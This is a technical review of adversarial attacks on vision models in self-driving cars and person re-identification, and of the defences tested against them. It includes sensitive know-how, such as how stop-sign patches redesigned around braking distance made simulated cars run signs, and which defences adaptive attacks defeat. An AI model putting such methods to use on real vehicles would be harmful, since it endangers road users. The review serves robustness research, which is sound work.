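An attacker who doesn't know which network a car uses has a further problem, because a patch's effect depends on the model. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) trained a patch of 200 × 200 pixels, about 2% of a Cityscapes frame, against each of seven models. Each patch worked on its own model, but some worked better than others. Compared with a random patch, the trained patch lowered mIoU from 68.4 to 29.9 for BiSeNetV2, from 81.2 to 44.9 for SegFormer, a transformer, and by only 3.5 points for ICNet.

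The patches had almost no effect on other models, lowering mIoU by at most 0.3 points compared with a random patch, even when transferred between three sizes of the same network, PIDNet. In the convolutional networks, the errors stayed close to the patch, while SegFormer mislabeled sky and trees far from it as "building".

These results don't show whether an error would last on the road. Shekhar and colleagues resized and flipped the street images during training but then always pasted the patch in the centre at the same size. A real poster grows in the image as the car approaches. They also trained each patch against a single model, and a patch trained against several might transfer better.

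In their supplementary material (2022), Nesti and colleagues report that patches transferred somewhat better between models on Cityscapes. DDRNet's mIoU was 62 with a patch made for ICNet and 71 with a random patch. But in the simulator, their patches also had almost no effect on other models.

### A false manhole cover

Attackers can also place a patch in the car's path instead of on a roadside billboard. *Adversarial Manhole* (Suryanto, Adiputra et al., 2024) presents a patch that looks like a manhole cover and attacks two models at once. It is meant to make a depth model estimate that something is very close and a segmentation model label the patch as a wall, a person or another obstacle, so that the car stops or swerves.

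In still images from CARLA, the patch caused an average depth error of 43%, and DDRNet mislabeled 96% of the road pixels covered by the patch. Ordinary manhole covers had no effect on the labels. The depth errors covered 2.3 times the area of the patch, while DDRNet's wrong labels covered about the same area as the patch. ICNet was more vulnerable, mislabeling an area roughly three times the size of the patch.

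Suryanto and colleagues then filmed a car driving towards the patch in the simulator. The depth model didn't go wrong until the car was 2.4 metres from the patch, and DDRNet not until 2.2 metres. At its peak, the patch changed 75% of the labels DDRNet gave it. A car moving at 30 km/h covers 2.2 metres in about a quarter of a second. Even if it braked at once, at 6 m/s², it would slow by only 6 km/h before reaching the patch. Suryanto and colleagues had trained the patch for distances of 1.8 to 2.6 metres, so one trained for longer distances might work from farther away. They didn't connect either model to a car's controls, so they didn't test whether a car would brake at all.

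Suryanto and colleagues recommend certified defences like those in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022).

### From a wrong output to a wrong action

In driving software, a tracker connects detections across frames, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2023) measured how much these steps protect a car from patches that hide stop signs from object detectors.

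Researchers printed the altered signs and filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away to measure how often each detector recognised them at each distance. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph while its software dropped detections at the measured rates. The most successful attack hid the sign 71.2% of the time on average, but the car stopped in every run under every attack.

The 71.2% figure is misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest, the detector, YOLOv2, didn't recognise an unaltered sign either. In the two nearest ranges, the patch lowered the detection rate from 100% to 58% and 90%. In the next two, YOLOv2 recognised the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

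The tracker offset the remaining effect of the attacks. With the settings of the driving platform Baidu Apollo, it starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If an attack hides the sign in 60% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance that six given frames are all misses is $0.6^6$, or about 5%. If it hides the sign in 98% of frames, the chance is 89%. Real frames aren't independent, because a patch that works from one angle probably still works a fraction of a second later. The simulation didn't account for this, which may have made the attacks look weaker than they are.

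Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how a car approaches a sign and brakes. The attack has to hide the sign from the distance at which the detector would first detect it until the car is too close to brake in time. They optimised the patches for that stretch of road and for the sizes at which the sign would appear from a moving car.

| Detector | Frames in which the attack hides the sign, original → redesigned | Car runs the sign, original | Redesigned, 25 mph | Redesigned, 30 mph | Redesigned, 35 mph |
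|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 0% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 0% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

A dash marks speeds excluded because the car also ran unaltered signs. Each figure comes from ten runs. Raising the detector-level success rate by about 20 percentage points turned a harmless attack into one that nearly always worked at the higher speeds. The original YOLOv2 attack had a higher average detector-level success rate than the redesigned YOLOv5 attack, but it never made the car run a sign.

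Pedestrians were less well protected. An existing T-shirt pattern made the simulated car hit the wearer in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version did so in 82%. The car in those tests used only a camera to detect the pedestrian.

### Stopping a car is easier than steering it

Some driving models predict a path or control commands directly from images, without separate detectors. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three of these models, TCP, NEAT and Rails, as complete driving agents in CARLA. They knew the weights of each model but not the rules and controllers around it.

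A patch on the road brought all three cars to a stop. A random patch didn't stop TCP, and neither did one optimised without accounting for the simulator's lighting. Wong and colleagues made the patch's colours easier to predict by turning off lighting effects on it, which an attacker couldn't do outdoors.

Steering was much harder to attack. The patches made TCP's model predict a left turn on a straight road, but the car stayed in its lane. If the predicted path points too far from the next GPS point on the route, TCP follows the GPS direction instead. The attack worked only after Wong and colleagues switched this rule off. They calculated that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of places in the simulated town. NEAT kept to the correct path even without its rules, probably because of its controller.

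The difference makes sense because a GPS route shows where the road goes but not whether something is blocking it, so it can be used to correct a false turn but not a false obstacle.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) found a similar difference with another kind of attack, in which the attacker forges the sensor data that cars share with each other. Forging a vehicle's position to place it in the victim's lane made the victim's car brake for no reason on 9 of 12 simulated roads and halved its speed within a second. Forging a stopped vehicle's position to place it outside the lane delayed braking in only 4 of 10 cases, but in the worst case the car was 0.1 seconds from a crash and still travelling at 22 km/h.

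### What the rest of the car can absorb

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so ink on a flat surface barely changes the shape it measures. If a patch erases the woman in the red coat from the camera's class map, the lidar still registers something the size of a person on the crossing. It would also register a flat road where the manhole patch creates a false wall. A car that relies on cameras alone doesn't have this check. Even with lidar, the software has to decide which sensor to trust when the two disagree, and braking whenever either one detects an obstacle makes false stops more likely. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work on physical objects that fool lidar and camera together.

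A stored map can expose the error when a model labels the road as pavement, but it can't help with pedestrians because it doesn't show where they are. Some newer systems build the map from the car's own cameras during the drive, so what an attacker shows the cameras can affect the map too.

A brief or distant perception error may not affect a planner, but ordinary errors can still make it fail. *EMPERROR* (2024) searched for errors that would make a planner cause a collision, while keeping them about as large as a real detector's. Some made the planner brake suddenly or accelerate in stationary traffic.

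An error is therefore most likely to go uncorrected if it lies in the car's path, lasts longer than the tracker's memory, begins before the car has to brake, and concerns something that no other sensor or map can check. The tracker may help less with segmentation than it did with stop signs, because it follows objects and a strip of road mislabelled as pavement isn't one. Whether the software smooths out such an error over time depends on its design.

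### Do cars still use segmentation?

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls segmentation a critical task in automated driving and says that transformers have become the mainstream models for it, though their robustness is still an open problem. But a car can also drive without a class label for every pixel. An occupancy network predicts which small blocks of space around the car are filled, and an end-to-end model turns sensor data into a planned path. Developers can still use segmentation as an extra task when training these models.

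Wong and colleagues list nine open-source agents. The three that use lidar are from 2022 and 2023, and all three predict a path. These are research systems, and carmakers publish little about their current software, so it is uncertain how many production cars still base decisions on a class map. None of the segmentation studies above attacked a production car.

Models that replace the class map are also vulnerable, since they too start from camera images. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) attacked models that draw the road map while driving. A patch lowered road-boundary accuracy from 48.9% to 39.0%, and the share of scenes in which the planner could no longer reach part of its route rose by 17 points to 44%. Larger losses in map accuracy didn't always disturb the planner more.

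In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), images made to fool a mapping model also fooled VAD, an end-to-end model the attacker knew nothing about. They moved its planned path by 0.54 metres on average and 0.89 metres at the farthest point. For comparison, a 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has about 0.85 metres on each side. These attacks changed the whole image, so they provide little evidence about whether a poster attack would transfer as well.

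The attack in *Off the Rails* (2026), which had access to the planner's gradients, reached a collision rate of 63% for the planner DiffusionDrive and 49% for GTRS-Dense. Without the part of the attack's loss that pushes the car forward, the rates were 41% and 18%. Here too, the attack changed the car's speed more easily than its direction.

Some of these figures come from replayed recordings, in which the car's decisions don't affect what it sees next. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows that such tests can be unreliable. Training on one set of scenes gave DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate on replayed attacks, but when the planner controlled the car, it crashed in 38.8% of cases, no better than before. *ReasonBreak* (2026) studied attacks on driving models that reason in words, and likewise found that the harm depends on the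 model and the type of accident and can't be inferred from errors in the planned path.

### How strong is the case for concern?

The stop-sign attacks give the best reason to worry. The first ones failed because their designers had optimised for the wrong distances, and the same car ran the signs once someone corrected the distances. Nobody has yet designed a segmentation patch around a car's braking distance in the same way, so the weak results with billboards and manhole covers may partly reflect weak attacks. Poor transfer between models is also less reassuring than it looks, because carmakers install the same software in many cars, and an attacker who extracts the weights from one has the right model for all the others.

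An attacker has much simpler options than an adversarial patch. Covering a stop sign with a bag or leaving a cardboard box on the road requires no knowledge of neural networks. A patch has the advantage that human drivers may ignore it, so it could stay in place for weeks. But the patches that work best are large, and the one designed to go unnoticed works only from about two metres away.

Segmentation patches currently seem unlikely to make a car hit a pedestrian. A patch would have to hide people it wasn't designed to hide, over the whole braking distance, without lidar detecting them. The best attempts fail to meet the first requirement. Unnecessary braking is a more realistic danger. A patch would only have to create a false obstacle, which GPS can't correct, and patches have already caused such braking in simulated cars, though by attacking other kinds of model. On a fast road, braking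 like this could lead to a rear-end crash.

A decisive test would use a simulated car controlled by a segmentation model, both with and without lidar. Researchers would optimise a patch for the distances at which the car has to decide, then compare the number of stops and collisions it causes with the number caused by an ordinary poster of the same size.

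## Can re-identification models be trained to resist?

Training can make a re-ID network much harder to attack, but someone who has its weights can still cause many wrong matches. With the strongest defence discussed below, the top match is correct in 88% of searches without an attack and in 55% under a white-box attack at 8/255. An undefended network gets almost no searches right under the same attack. Some other defences have much higher published scores, but their designers tested them with images computed to fool a different network.

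### Retraining on stored images

Bai and colleagues turned their own metric attack into training data:

1. Train a re-ID network as usual.
2. Use each training image in turn as a query, attack the training set with the network's weights, and store the altered images.
3. Train a new network on the original and altered images together.

On Market-1501, this raised a ResNet-50's mAP on the attacked gallery from 0.37 to 74.1. Its clean mAP fell only from 77.5 to 76.7, but that of a ResNet-50 trained with the triplet loss fell from 67.9 to 59.9.

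The two scores come from different kinds of attack, so they don't show that retraining is the almost complete cure it appears to be. Bai and colleagues computed the attacked gallery with the original network's weights, which makes it a white-box attack on that network but only a transfer attack on the retrained one. A fairer comparison uses gallery images computed with a ResNeXt-50, which have to transfer to both networks. On those images, mAP was 26.9 for the original network and 72.6 for the retrained one, so retraining does help against an attacker who has only a surrogate model.

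Retraining on stored adversarial images gives no protection against an attacker who has the new weights. Bouniot and colleagues rebuilt this defence and attacked the retrained network directly, with a perturbation limit of 5/255. Its mAP fell from 70.1 to 2.6 under the metric attack and to 0.6 under the furthest-negative attack. The undefended network scored 3.2 and 0.5 under the same attacks. The stored images cover only the old network's weaknesses, and retraining produces a network with new ones.

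### Attacking the network while it learns

Adversarial training avoids this problem by computing new attacked images throughout training, always with the current weights. For re-ID, it amounts to

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{train}(x+\hat\delta,\, y)\bigr], \qquad \hat\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{metric}(x+\delta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_{metric}$ rewards the attack for distorting distances, and $L_{train}$ is the usual cross-entropy or triplet loss. In practice, a few steps of a metric attack approximate the maximum.

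Most metric attacks need a second picture of the same person, and an ordinary random batch may not contain one, so Bouniot and colleagues draw extra pictures from the training set for each image they attack. They trained one network against the self-metric attack and another against the furthest-negative attack, using four pictures of the same person and one of somebody else. A furthest-negative attack at 5/255, computed with each network's own weights, reduced mAP from 68.1 to 11.8 for the first network and from 70.0 to 16.8 for the second. An undefended network had a clean mAP of 76.0, so both kinds of training lowered clean accuracy, but training against the stronger attack did not lower it further.

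*Towards Robust Person Re-Identification by Adversarial Training With Dynamic Attack Strategy* (Wei, Pan and colleagues, 2024) varies the attack budget during training. *RobusTReID* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adapts adversarial training to vision transformers. It aims to preserve accuracy on clean images by representing clean and attacked images along separate paths in the network.

### The dual-invariant defence, step by step

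The most elaborate of these methods is the debiased dual-invariant defence, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. It is partly a response to uneven training data. Some people in a re-ID dataset appear in many more images than others, and a person's images are often nearly identical frames from one video. The method works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce pictures of the people in the training set. Use it to add pictures of people who have few, and to add views from other cameras for people whom one camera photographed most of the time.
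2. Run the furthest-negative attack on each training image $x$ for eight steps at 5/255, which gives an attacked image $\hat{x}$.
3. Change the strength of the perturbation at random, and adjust the training label to match.
4. Train a discriminator to tell embeddings of clean images from embeddings of attacked ones, and train the re-ID network to make them indistinguishable.
5. Split each batch 3 to 1. Make a trial update on the larger part, measure the loss on the smaller part, and then change the original weights to reduce both losses.

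Step 3 is what Zhou and colleagues call farthest negative extension softening. It combines two operations on the image, which simplify to

$$x^{adv} = x + 1.5\,(1-\omega)(\hat{x} - x),$$

with $\omega$ drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.8. The final perturbation is thus between 0.3 and 1.05 times as strong as the one from step 2, or about 1.5 to 5.25 brightness levels.

The label changes too, because the attack pulls each picture towards the person whose embeddings are farthest away. At $\omega = 0.5$, the true person gets a target probability of 0.92 and that farthest person gets about 0.005, some 50 times the probability for anyone else in the training set. The softer label is meant to keep the network from overfitting to the training identities.

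The two "invariants" are features that stay the same under attack (step 4) and features that also work for unfamiliar people (step 5). Step 5 resembles the rehearsals that MTGA uses to train its attack generator. Zhou and colleagues also intend it to prepare the network for unfamiliar attacks, but both parts of the batch contain images from the same attack, so the step never simulates an unfamiliar one.

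The table gives mAP for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501. The attacks alter the query at 8/255 and run for 16 steps.

| Defence | No attack | Furthest-negative | Metric attack with a second picture | Self-metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Median filter | 78.6 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Both filters | 77.2 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Retraining on stored images | 76.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
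| Earlier adversarial training | 69.7 | 8.6 | 18.0 | 22.9 |
| Variable budgets | 69.8 | 12.7 | 22.3 | 32.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues' baseline | 67.2 | 28.4 | 34.0 | 45.4 |
| Full dual-invariant defence | 68.5 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 50.1 |

The full defence scored best under every attack. On APNet, an attention-based re-ID network, its mAP under the furthest-negative attack was 37.4, compared with 14.1 for variable budgets.

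The defence may lower clean mAP by more than the reported drop from 78.5 to 68.5. Zhou and colleagues copied the results for earlier defences from Wei and colleagues, apparently along with the undefended network's score, so the two scores probably come from different training set-ups. In a separate test with a larger ResNet-101, the defence lowered clean mAP from 86.1 to 70.2.

### Where the improvement comes from

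The baseline in the table is ordinary adversarial training with the furthest-negative attack and none of the new components. It reaches 28.4, while the earlier version of much the same idea reached only 8.6. The full defence scores 23.4 points higher than that earlier version, but the new components account for only 3.6 of those points. Differences in the losses, batch size or code could explain the rest.

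Each component helps a little when added to the baseline alone. The generated images raise mAP under attack to 29.9, the rehearsals to 29.5, the discriminator to 30.3, and the random strengths and softer labels to 31.0. The sum of these gains is about twice the gain from using all the components together, so their effects partly overlap.

Batch size matters about as much as the new components. Halving it from 64 images to 32 raised the baseline's score from 28.4 to 30.7, and increasing it to 256 lowered the score to 23.1. The full defence also improved with the smaller batch, to 33.4. Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best run, which makes differences of a point or two hard to interpret.

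The generated images are supposed to make the network treat people more equally. According to Zhou and colleagues, accuracy varies less between people than with the baseline, but it still varies a lot, with a mean mAP of 68 and a standard deviation of about 23 points across individuals.

All this slows training. One pass through Market-1501 takes 21 seconds for an undefended ResNet-50, 329 seconds for the baseline and 546 seconds for the full defence. Zhou and colleagues call the last two comparable, though the full defence takes 66% longer. Either may be acceptable for a system trained once and used for years.

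### Robustness that leaves with the classifier

Adversarial training often changes both the classifier and the layers below it, so some of the robustness may depend on the classifier and disappear when engineers discard it.

Zhou and colleagues tested this idea with classifiers on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially, froze every layer below the classifier and retrained the classifier on clean images. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 87.3% to 88.1%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 54.0% to 50.8%. A ResNet-50's accuracy under attack fell from 53.1% to 50.2%. These drops of about three points suggest that some robustness depends on the original classifier, but most of it is in the layers below. The experiment can't show how much robustness a re-ID network loses when its classifier is removed, because it replaced the classifier and measured label accuracy rather than distances.

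Zhou and colleagues ran a comparison closer to the real task, on Market-1501. They trained one network against PGD on the classification loss and another against the furthest-negative attack. Under the self-metric attack, the first network had an mAP of 36.3 and the second 45.4. Under the furthest-negative attack, the scores were closer, 26.2 and 28.4.

A possible explanation is that the embedding can move in many directions without changing the logits. Training against a metric attack addresses this movement, but training against a classification attack does little to limit it.

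### New people, new cameras

The people in a re-ID test set are always new to the network, so the scores above already reflect some generalisation. Testing on a different set of cameras is harder. When Zhou and colleagues trained the full defence on Market-1501 and tested it on DukeMTMC-reID, mAP was 19.1 without an attack and 6.2 under the furthest-negative attack. When the datasets were swapped, mAP was 21.9 and 7.9.

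Most of this loss comes from the unfamiliar cameras rather than from attacks, since undefended networks also do badly on them, with clean scores of 15.1 and 25.2. Under attack, the defended network keeps about a third of its clean mAP on the new dataset, compared with nearly half on the dataset it was trained for. Much of the robustness therefore carries over, but searches on the new dataset are unreliable even without an attack.

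Results differ on whether adversarial training makes it harder for models to adapt to new cameras. Gong and colleagues found that the method of Bouniot and colleagues lowered clean mAP from 18.9 to 11.4 for transfer from Market-1501 to DukeMTMC-reID. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the adversarially trained baseline did slightly better than an undefended network on the same transfer, but worse from DukeMTMC-reID to Market-1501.

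The loss of clean accuracy is a bigger problem on larger datasets. On MSMT17, the full defence lowered a ResNet-50's clean mAP from 48.1 to 23.4 and its clean rank-1 from 76.6% to 49.8%. The defended model's mAP was 10.6 under the furthest-negative attack. An operator of a similarly large camera network would lose about a third of the correct top matches in everyday searches. For most systems, partial protection against attacks that may never come does not justify that loss.

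### Making the network rely less on colour

Gong and colleagues wanted to avoid adversarial training. They noticed that attacked queries tend to return people in clothes of different colours, and concluded that the attacks mainly disturb colour. Their joint defence has two parts.

The first part changes a small share of the training images. It replaces one or two of the three colour channels with a grey or sketch-like version of the picture, or replaces only a random rectangle, so the network has to learn more from outlines. The second part filters images during searches by repeatedly shrinking and enlarging them to break up fine noise. It resizes each crop to 110 × 50 pixels, then to 220 × 100, back to 110 × 50, and finally to the network's input size of 256 × 128.

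At a perturbation size of 5/255, the combination raised mAP on Market-1501 from 4.3 to 27.8 under the metric attack and from 11.1 to 60.1 under the self-metric attack. Clean mAP fell only from 72.2 to 70.3, a much smaller drop than with adversarial training.

In further tests, most of the protection came from the resizing filter. Under Gong and colleagues' own colour attack, mAP was 16.1 for the undefended network, 27.6 with the changed training images and 63.9 once the filter was added. These tests use re-ranking, a common extra step that reorders the results by how the images resemble each other, which raises all the scores.

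Resizing is a weak foundation for a defence because it simply averages neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can include it in the gradient calculation. Gong and colleagues write that the filter would still work against an attacker who knows about it if the sizes varied at random, but they report no test of this. Expectation over transformation was designed for this kind of randomness, and it overcame most of the protection that similar filters gave segmentation models.

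### Training against universal perturbations

The universal attack MetaAttack also has a matching defence, which Yang, Weng and colleagues describe in *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers*. They keep the attack fixed and train a re-ID network on clean and attacked images. Each round makes a trial update on real photographs, then checks it on computer-generated images of people, using clean and attacked versions of both. The generated images add variety that would be expensive to photograph.

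With perturbations limited to 8/255, the defence raised mAP on Market-1501 from 0.4 to 31.7 under MetaAttack, and from 19.2 to 72.1 under the mis-ranking attack, which it had not trained on. On images that had not been attacked, mAP fell from 78.2 to 75.5. Under MetaAttack, the defended network reached only 10.2 without the artificial people and the trial updates, and 21.3 with the artificial people alone.

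The protection is sensitive to the budget: raising it to 12/255 cut mAP to 4.3. The tests also seem to repeat the mistake in the first re-ID defence, because Yang and colleagues apparently computed the attacks with an ordinary network and then applied them to the defended one. This is a reasonable test against an outsider who prepares one perturbation in advance, but it doesn't measure white-box robustness. Their defended network scores 50.2 under the self-metric attack, almost the same as the dual-invariant defence's 50.1, but only the dual-invariant network faced an attack computed with its own weights.

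### Filtering and detecting attacked queries

The table shows that simple filters offer almost no protection to a network with no other defence. Reducing the number of colour levels is meant to round away small changes, and a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Under the furthest-negative attack, mAP was only 1.3 even with both filters applied. A perturbation of eight levels is often large enough to survive rounding, and smooth parts of it can survive the median filter. JPEG compression did somewhat better against MTGA, but that was a transfer attack.

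A system can also try to recognise an attacked query and warn the operator. One approach is to run the query through several re-ID networks, called experts, and compare their results. For an ordinary photograph of the woman in the red coat, the experts should return many of the same pictures. The transfer tests by Bai and colleagues showed that an image computed to fool one network usually affects others less, so for an attacked query the experts' results would differ more.

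The attacker can respond by targeting all the expert networks together, as in the ensemble attack by Bai and colleagues. This might not avoid detection, because the networks can all be wrong and still return different people. To make them agree, the attacker could pull the query towards the same chosen person in every network, but this is impersonation, which is harder than evasion. A fair test of such a detector has to include this attack and count false alarms, since the networks may also return different matches for unaltered images in which the person is blurred or partly hidden.

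### Attackers who adapt

A defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and designs the attack to beat it. Bouniot and colleagues tested the stored-image defence this way, and the defence failed. The studies above include no such test of the colour-based defence or the one against universal attackers.

The evidence for online adversarial training is better. Bouniot and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues attacked the defended networks using those networks' own weights. During a search, these networks apply no filter or random step that could hide the gradient, so a standard metric attack already exploits the defence's actual weaknesses. However, the attacks ran for only 15 or 16 steps, and on segmentation models, longer attacks with better losses did much more damage. The same could be true here, and only a robustness certificate could rule it out.

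The choice of target might also matter. The furthest-negative attack pulls a picture's embedding towards that of the most distant person, which may be too far away to reach in a network trained to keep embeddings from moving far. Pulling towards strangers who are already close might work better against a defended network, but none of the tests of defended networks tried this.

The defended model is harder to attack without access to its weights. Zhou and colleagues computed perturbations at 8/255 on six surrogate models and applied them to the defended ResNet-50. Its mAP stayed between 62.6 and 67.3, compared with 68.5 on clean images, and a vision transformer was the most effective surrogate. This is the most encouraging result for a surveillance operator who keeps the weights secret. But unlike MTGA, these attacks were not designed to transfer, and the surrogates had no defence. The code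 for the dual-invariant defence is public, so an attacker could use it to train a surrogate and might find perturbations that transfer better.

All of these defence tests measure evasion. A network whose embeddings move less under attack should also make it harder to pass one person off as another, but none of the studies measured how often a defended system still returned the impersonated person first. They also limit the attack to changes of a few brightness levels, so they don't show whether a defended network would recognise somebody in printed adversarial clothing.

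## Are segmentation models trained against attacks really robust?

The best segmentation models trained against attacks are robust, but mainly on large objects. Stronger attacks left hardly any pixels correct in models trained with two early methods, which had seemed to protect them with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A later method, which starts from a network that is already robust, has resisted attacks better. On PASCAL VOC, it keeps 71.7% of pixels correct under perturbations of up to 8/255, although an attacker can still erase many small objects.

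### Half clean, half attacked

Adversarial training works much as it does for re-ID, except that the network learns the right label for every pixel. In *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) attacked half of each batch and left the other half clean, so that the network would still do well on ordinary images. They used PGD with three steps, no random start and a budget of about 8/255.

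They then added a scheme called DDC-AT, which treats pixels differently depending on how easily they flip:

1. Attack a clean image and compare the predictions before and after.
2. Send the clean pixels whose predicted class changed to an auxiliary branch, a second set of output layers on the same backbone.
3. Send all other clean pixels, and every pixel of the attacked image, to the main branch.
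4. Train a third branch to predict which pixels will flip, so that it can do the sorting.

As training goes on, fewer clean pixels flip, and the main branch ends up handling nearly all clean pixels. The finished model omits the other two branches, so it runs as fast as before.

On PASCAL VOC, a PSPNet trained this way had a clean mIoU of 76.0, compared with 76.9 for an undefended network. Under a six-step attack, it scored 33.8, while the undefended network scored 5.4 and a network trained without the extra branches, on batches in which half the images were attacked, scored 27.9. Under a two-step attack it scored 75.6, almost the same as on clean images. But each step changed a colour value by at most 2.55 brightness levels, so two steps could not reach the attack's limit of 7.65.

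Xu and colleagues reported that lengthening the attack to 10 or 20 steps changed mIoU by no more than 2.5 points. Gu and colleagues downloaded the trained models and found that longer attacks made a larger difference. The table shows results from four studies of the DDC-AT version of PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, all with an attack budget of about 8/255.

| Tested by | Attack | mIoU left |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2 steps | 75.6 |
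| Xu and colleagues | 6 steps | 33.8 |
| Gu and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 28.5 |
| Gu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 19.0 |
| Gu and colleagues | PGD, 100 steps | 10.5 |
| Croce and colleagues | SEA, three runs of 300 steps | 0.0 |
| Halmosi and colleagues | Ten attacks, strongest for each image | 0.0 |

Croce and colleagues found that the model also fails at much smaller budgets. At 2/255, SEA left 0.2% of pixels correct, and CosPGD left 7.1%.

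Gu and colleagues proposed SegPGD-AT, which keeps the half-clean batches but uses SegPGD to attack the other half. They reasoned that an attack that flips more pixels in the same number of steps should produce better training examples. On Cityscapes, a PSPNet trained with three-step PGD had an mIoU of 4.0 under a 100-step PGD attack, and one trained with three-step SegPGD had 13.0. With seven attack steps in training, the scores were 22.8 and 23.1. Adding steps therefore helped more than switching from PGD to SegPGD.

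In their supplementary results, a DeepLabV3 trained with three-step SegPGD had an mIoU of 18.2 when they attacked it with 100 steps of PGD using its own weights. When they used the same attack to compute perturbations on a PSPNet instead, the DeepLabV3's mIoU was 16.9. Since another network's weights produced a stronger attack, the white-box attack must be well short of the worst case.

### Ten attacks on 22 models

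Halmosi and colleagues were suspicious because these models seemed to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy, which rarely happens with image classifiers. They collected or trained 22 supposedly robust models and ran ten attacks on each, all at 8/255. The attacks included the losses from SEA, ALMAProx, two versions of dense adversary generation, and two new attacks that use Adam, a common training optimiser, to set the step sizes. For each image, they kept the result that was worst for the model. No single attack was strongest against every model.

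The table gives their results for PSPNet, with the clean score before each arrow and the score under attack after it.

| Training | VOC, pixel accuracy | VOC, mIoU | Cityscapes, pixel accuracy | Cityscapes, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 → 0.0 | 68.9 → 0.0 | 93.1 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | 91.4 → 0.0 | 67.5 → 0.0 | 92.8 → 0.0 | 63.9 → 0.0 |
| PGD, half the images attacked | 91.2 → 0.5 | 66.7 → 0.1 | 92.5 → 0.0 | 61.9 → 0.0 |
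| SegPGD, half attacked | 88.2 → 0.2 | 51.6 → 0.0 | 91.8 → 0.0 | 59.7 → 0.0 |
| PGD, all attacked | 79.3 → 39.3 | 24.3 → 5.4 | 83.8 → 51.5 | 32.7 → 16.4 |
| SegPGD, all attacked | 79.1 → 46.2 | 23.3 → 5.9 | 83.3 → 69.8 | 31.2 → 20.3 |

Every model trained on batches in which half the images were clean and half were attacked failed completely. Changing pixels by about half a brightness level made DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT models mislabel nearly a whole image, compared with a quarter of a level for undefended models. Ordinary image files can't store either change, so the difference has no practical value.

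The evidence against SegPGD-AT is slightly weaker than that against DDC-AT. Gu and colleagues had not published their models, so Halmosi and colleagues trained new ones, apparently with three attack steps instead of the original seven. The new PSPNet also had a much lower clean mIoU on PASCAL VOC than the DDC-AT model, whereas Gu and colleagues had reported nearly equal scores for the two methods. The original models may therefore be somewhat better than the retrained ones in the table.

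The reason half-clean training fails is still unclear. The network may learn to recognise the traces of a short attack and handle those images separately, which would let a longer attack with different traces succeed.

Attacking every training image preserves some robustness, but the PASCAL VOC figures make these models look more robust than they are. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation set, so a model that labelled everything as background would have a pixel accuracy of 74% and, with 21 classes, an mIoU of 74/21, or about 3.5. Under attack, the fully trained models have mIoUs of only 5.4 and 5.9. They correctly label about 40% of object pixels without an attack and 8% to 9% with one. The Cityscapes results are more convincing because evaluators ignore unlabelled pixels, but the mIoU without an attack is still only half that of an ordinary model.

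### Starting from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues showed that robustness doesn't have to take this much training. Segmentation models usually start from a backbone pretrained to classify images from ImageNet, a large labelled photo dataset. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no resistance to attacks, so adversarial training has to build it from scratch while also teaching the network to segment. Their method, PIR-AT, starts from a classifier already trained against attacks. The rest of the segmentation network starts from random weights, and training then uses PGD to attack every image with a budget of 4/255.

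The PASCAL VOC experiments used UPerNet, a segmentation architecture, with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. The robust version of this backbone classifies 72.7% of ImageNet images correctly, and 49.5% under attack at 4/255. The ordinary version classifies 80.9% correctly, and 0% under the same attack.

A training run with $k$ attack steps takes about $k+1$ times as much compute as ordinary training for the same number of epochs (passes through the data). The cost column below is based on this estimate. The other columns give pixel accuracy and mIoU under SEA.

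| Dataset and backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost, in ordinary epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| VOC, robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| VOC, ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| VOC, ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
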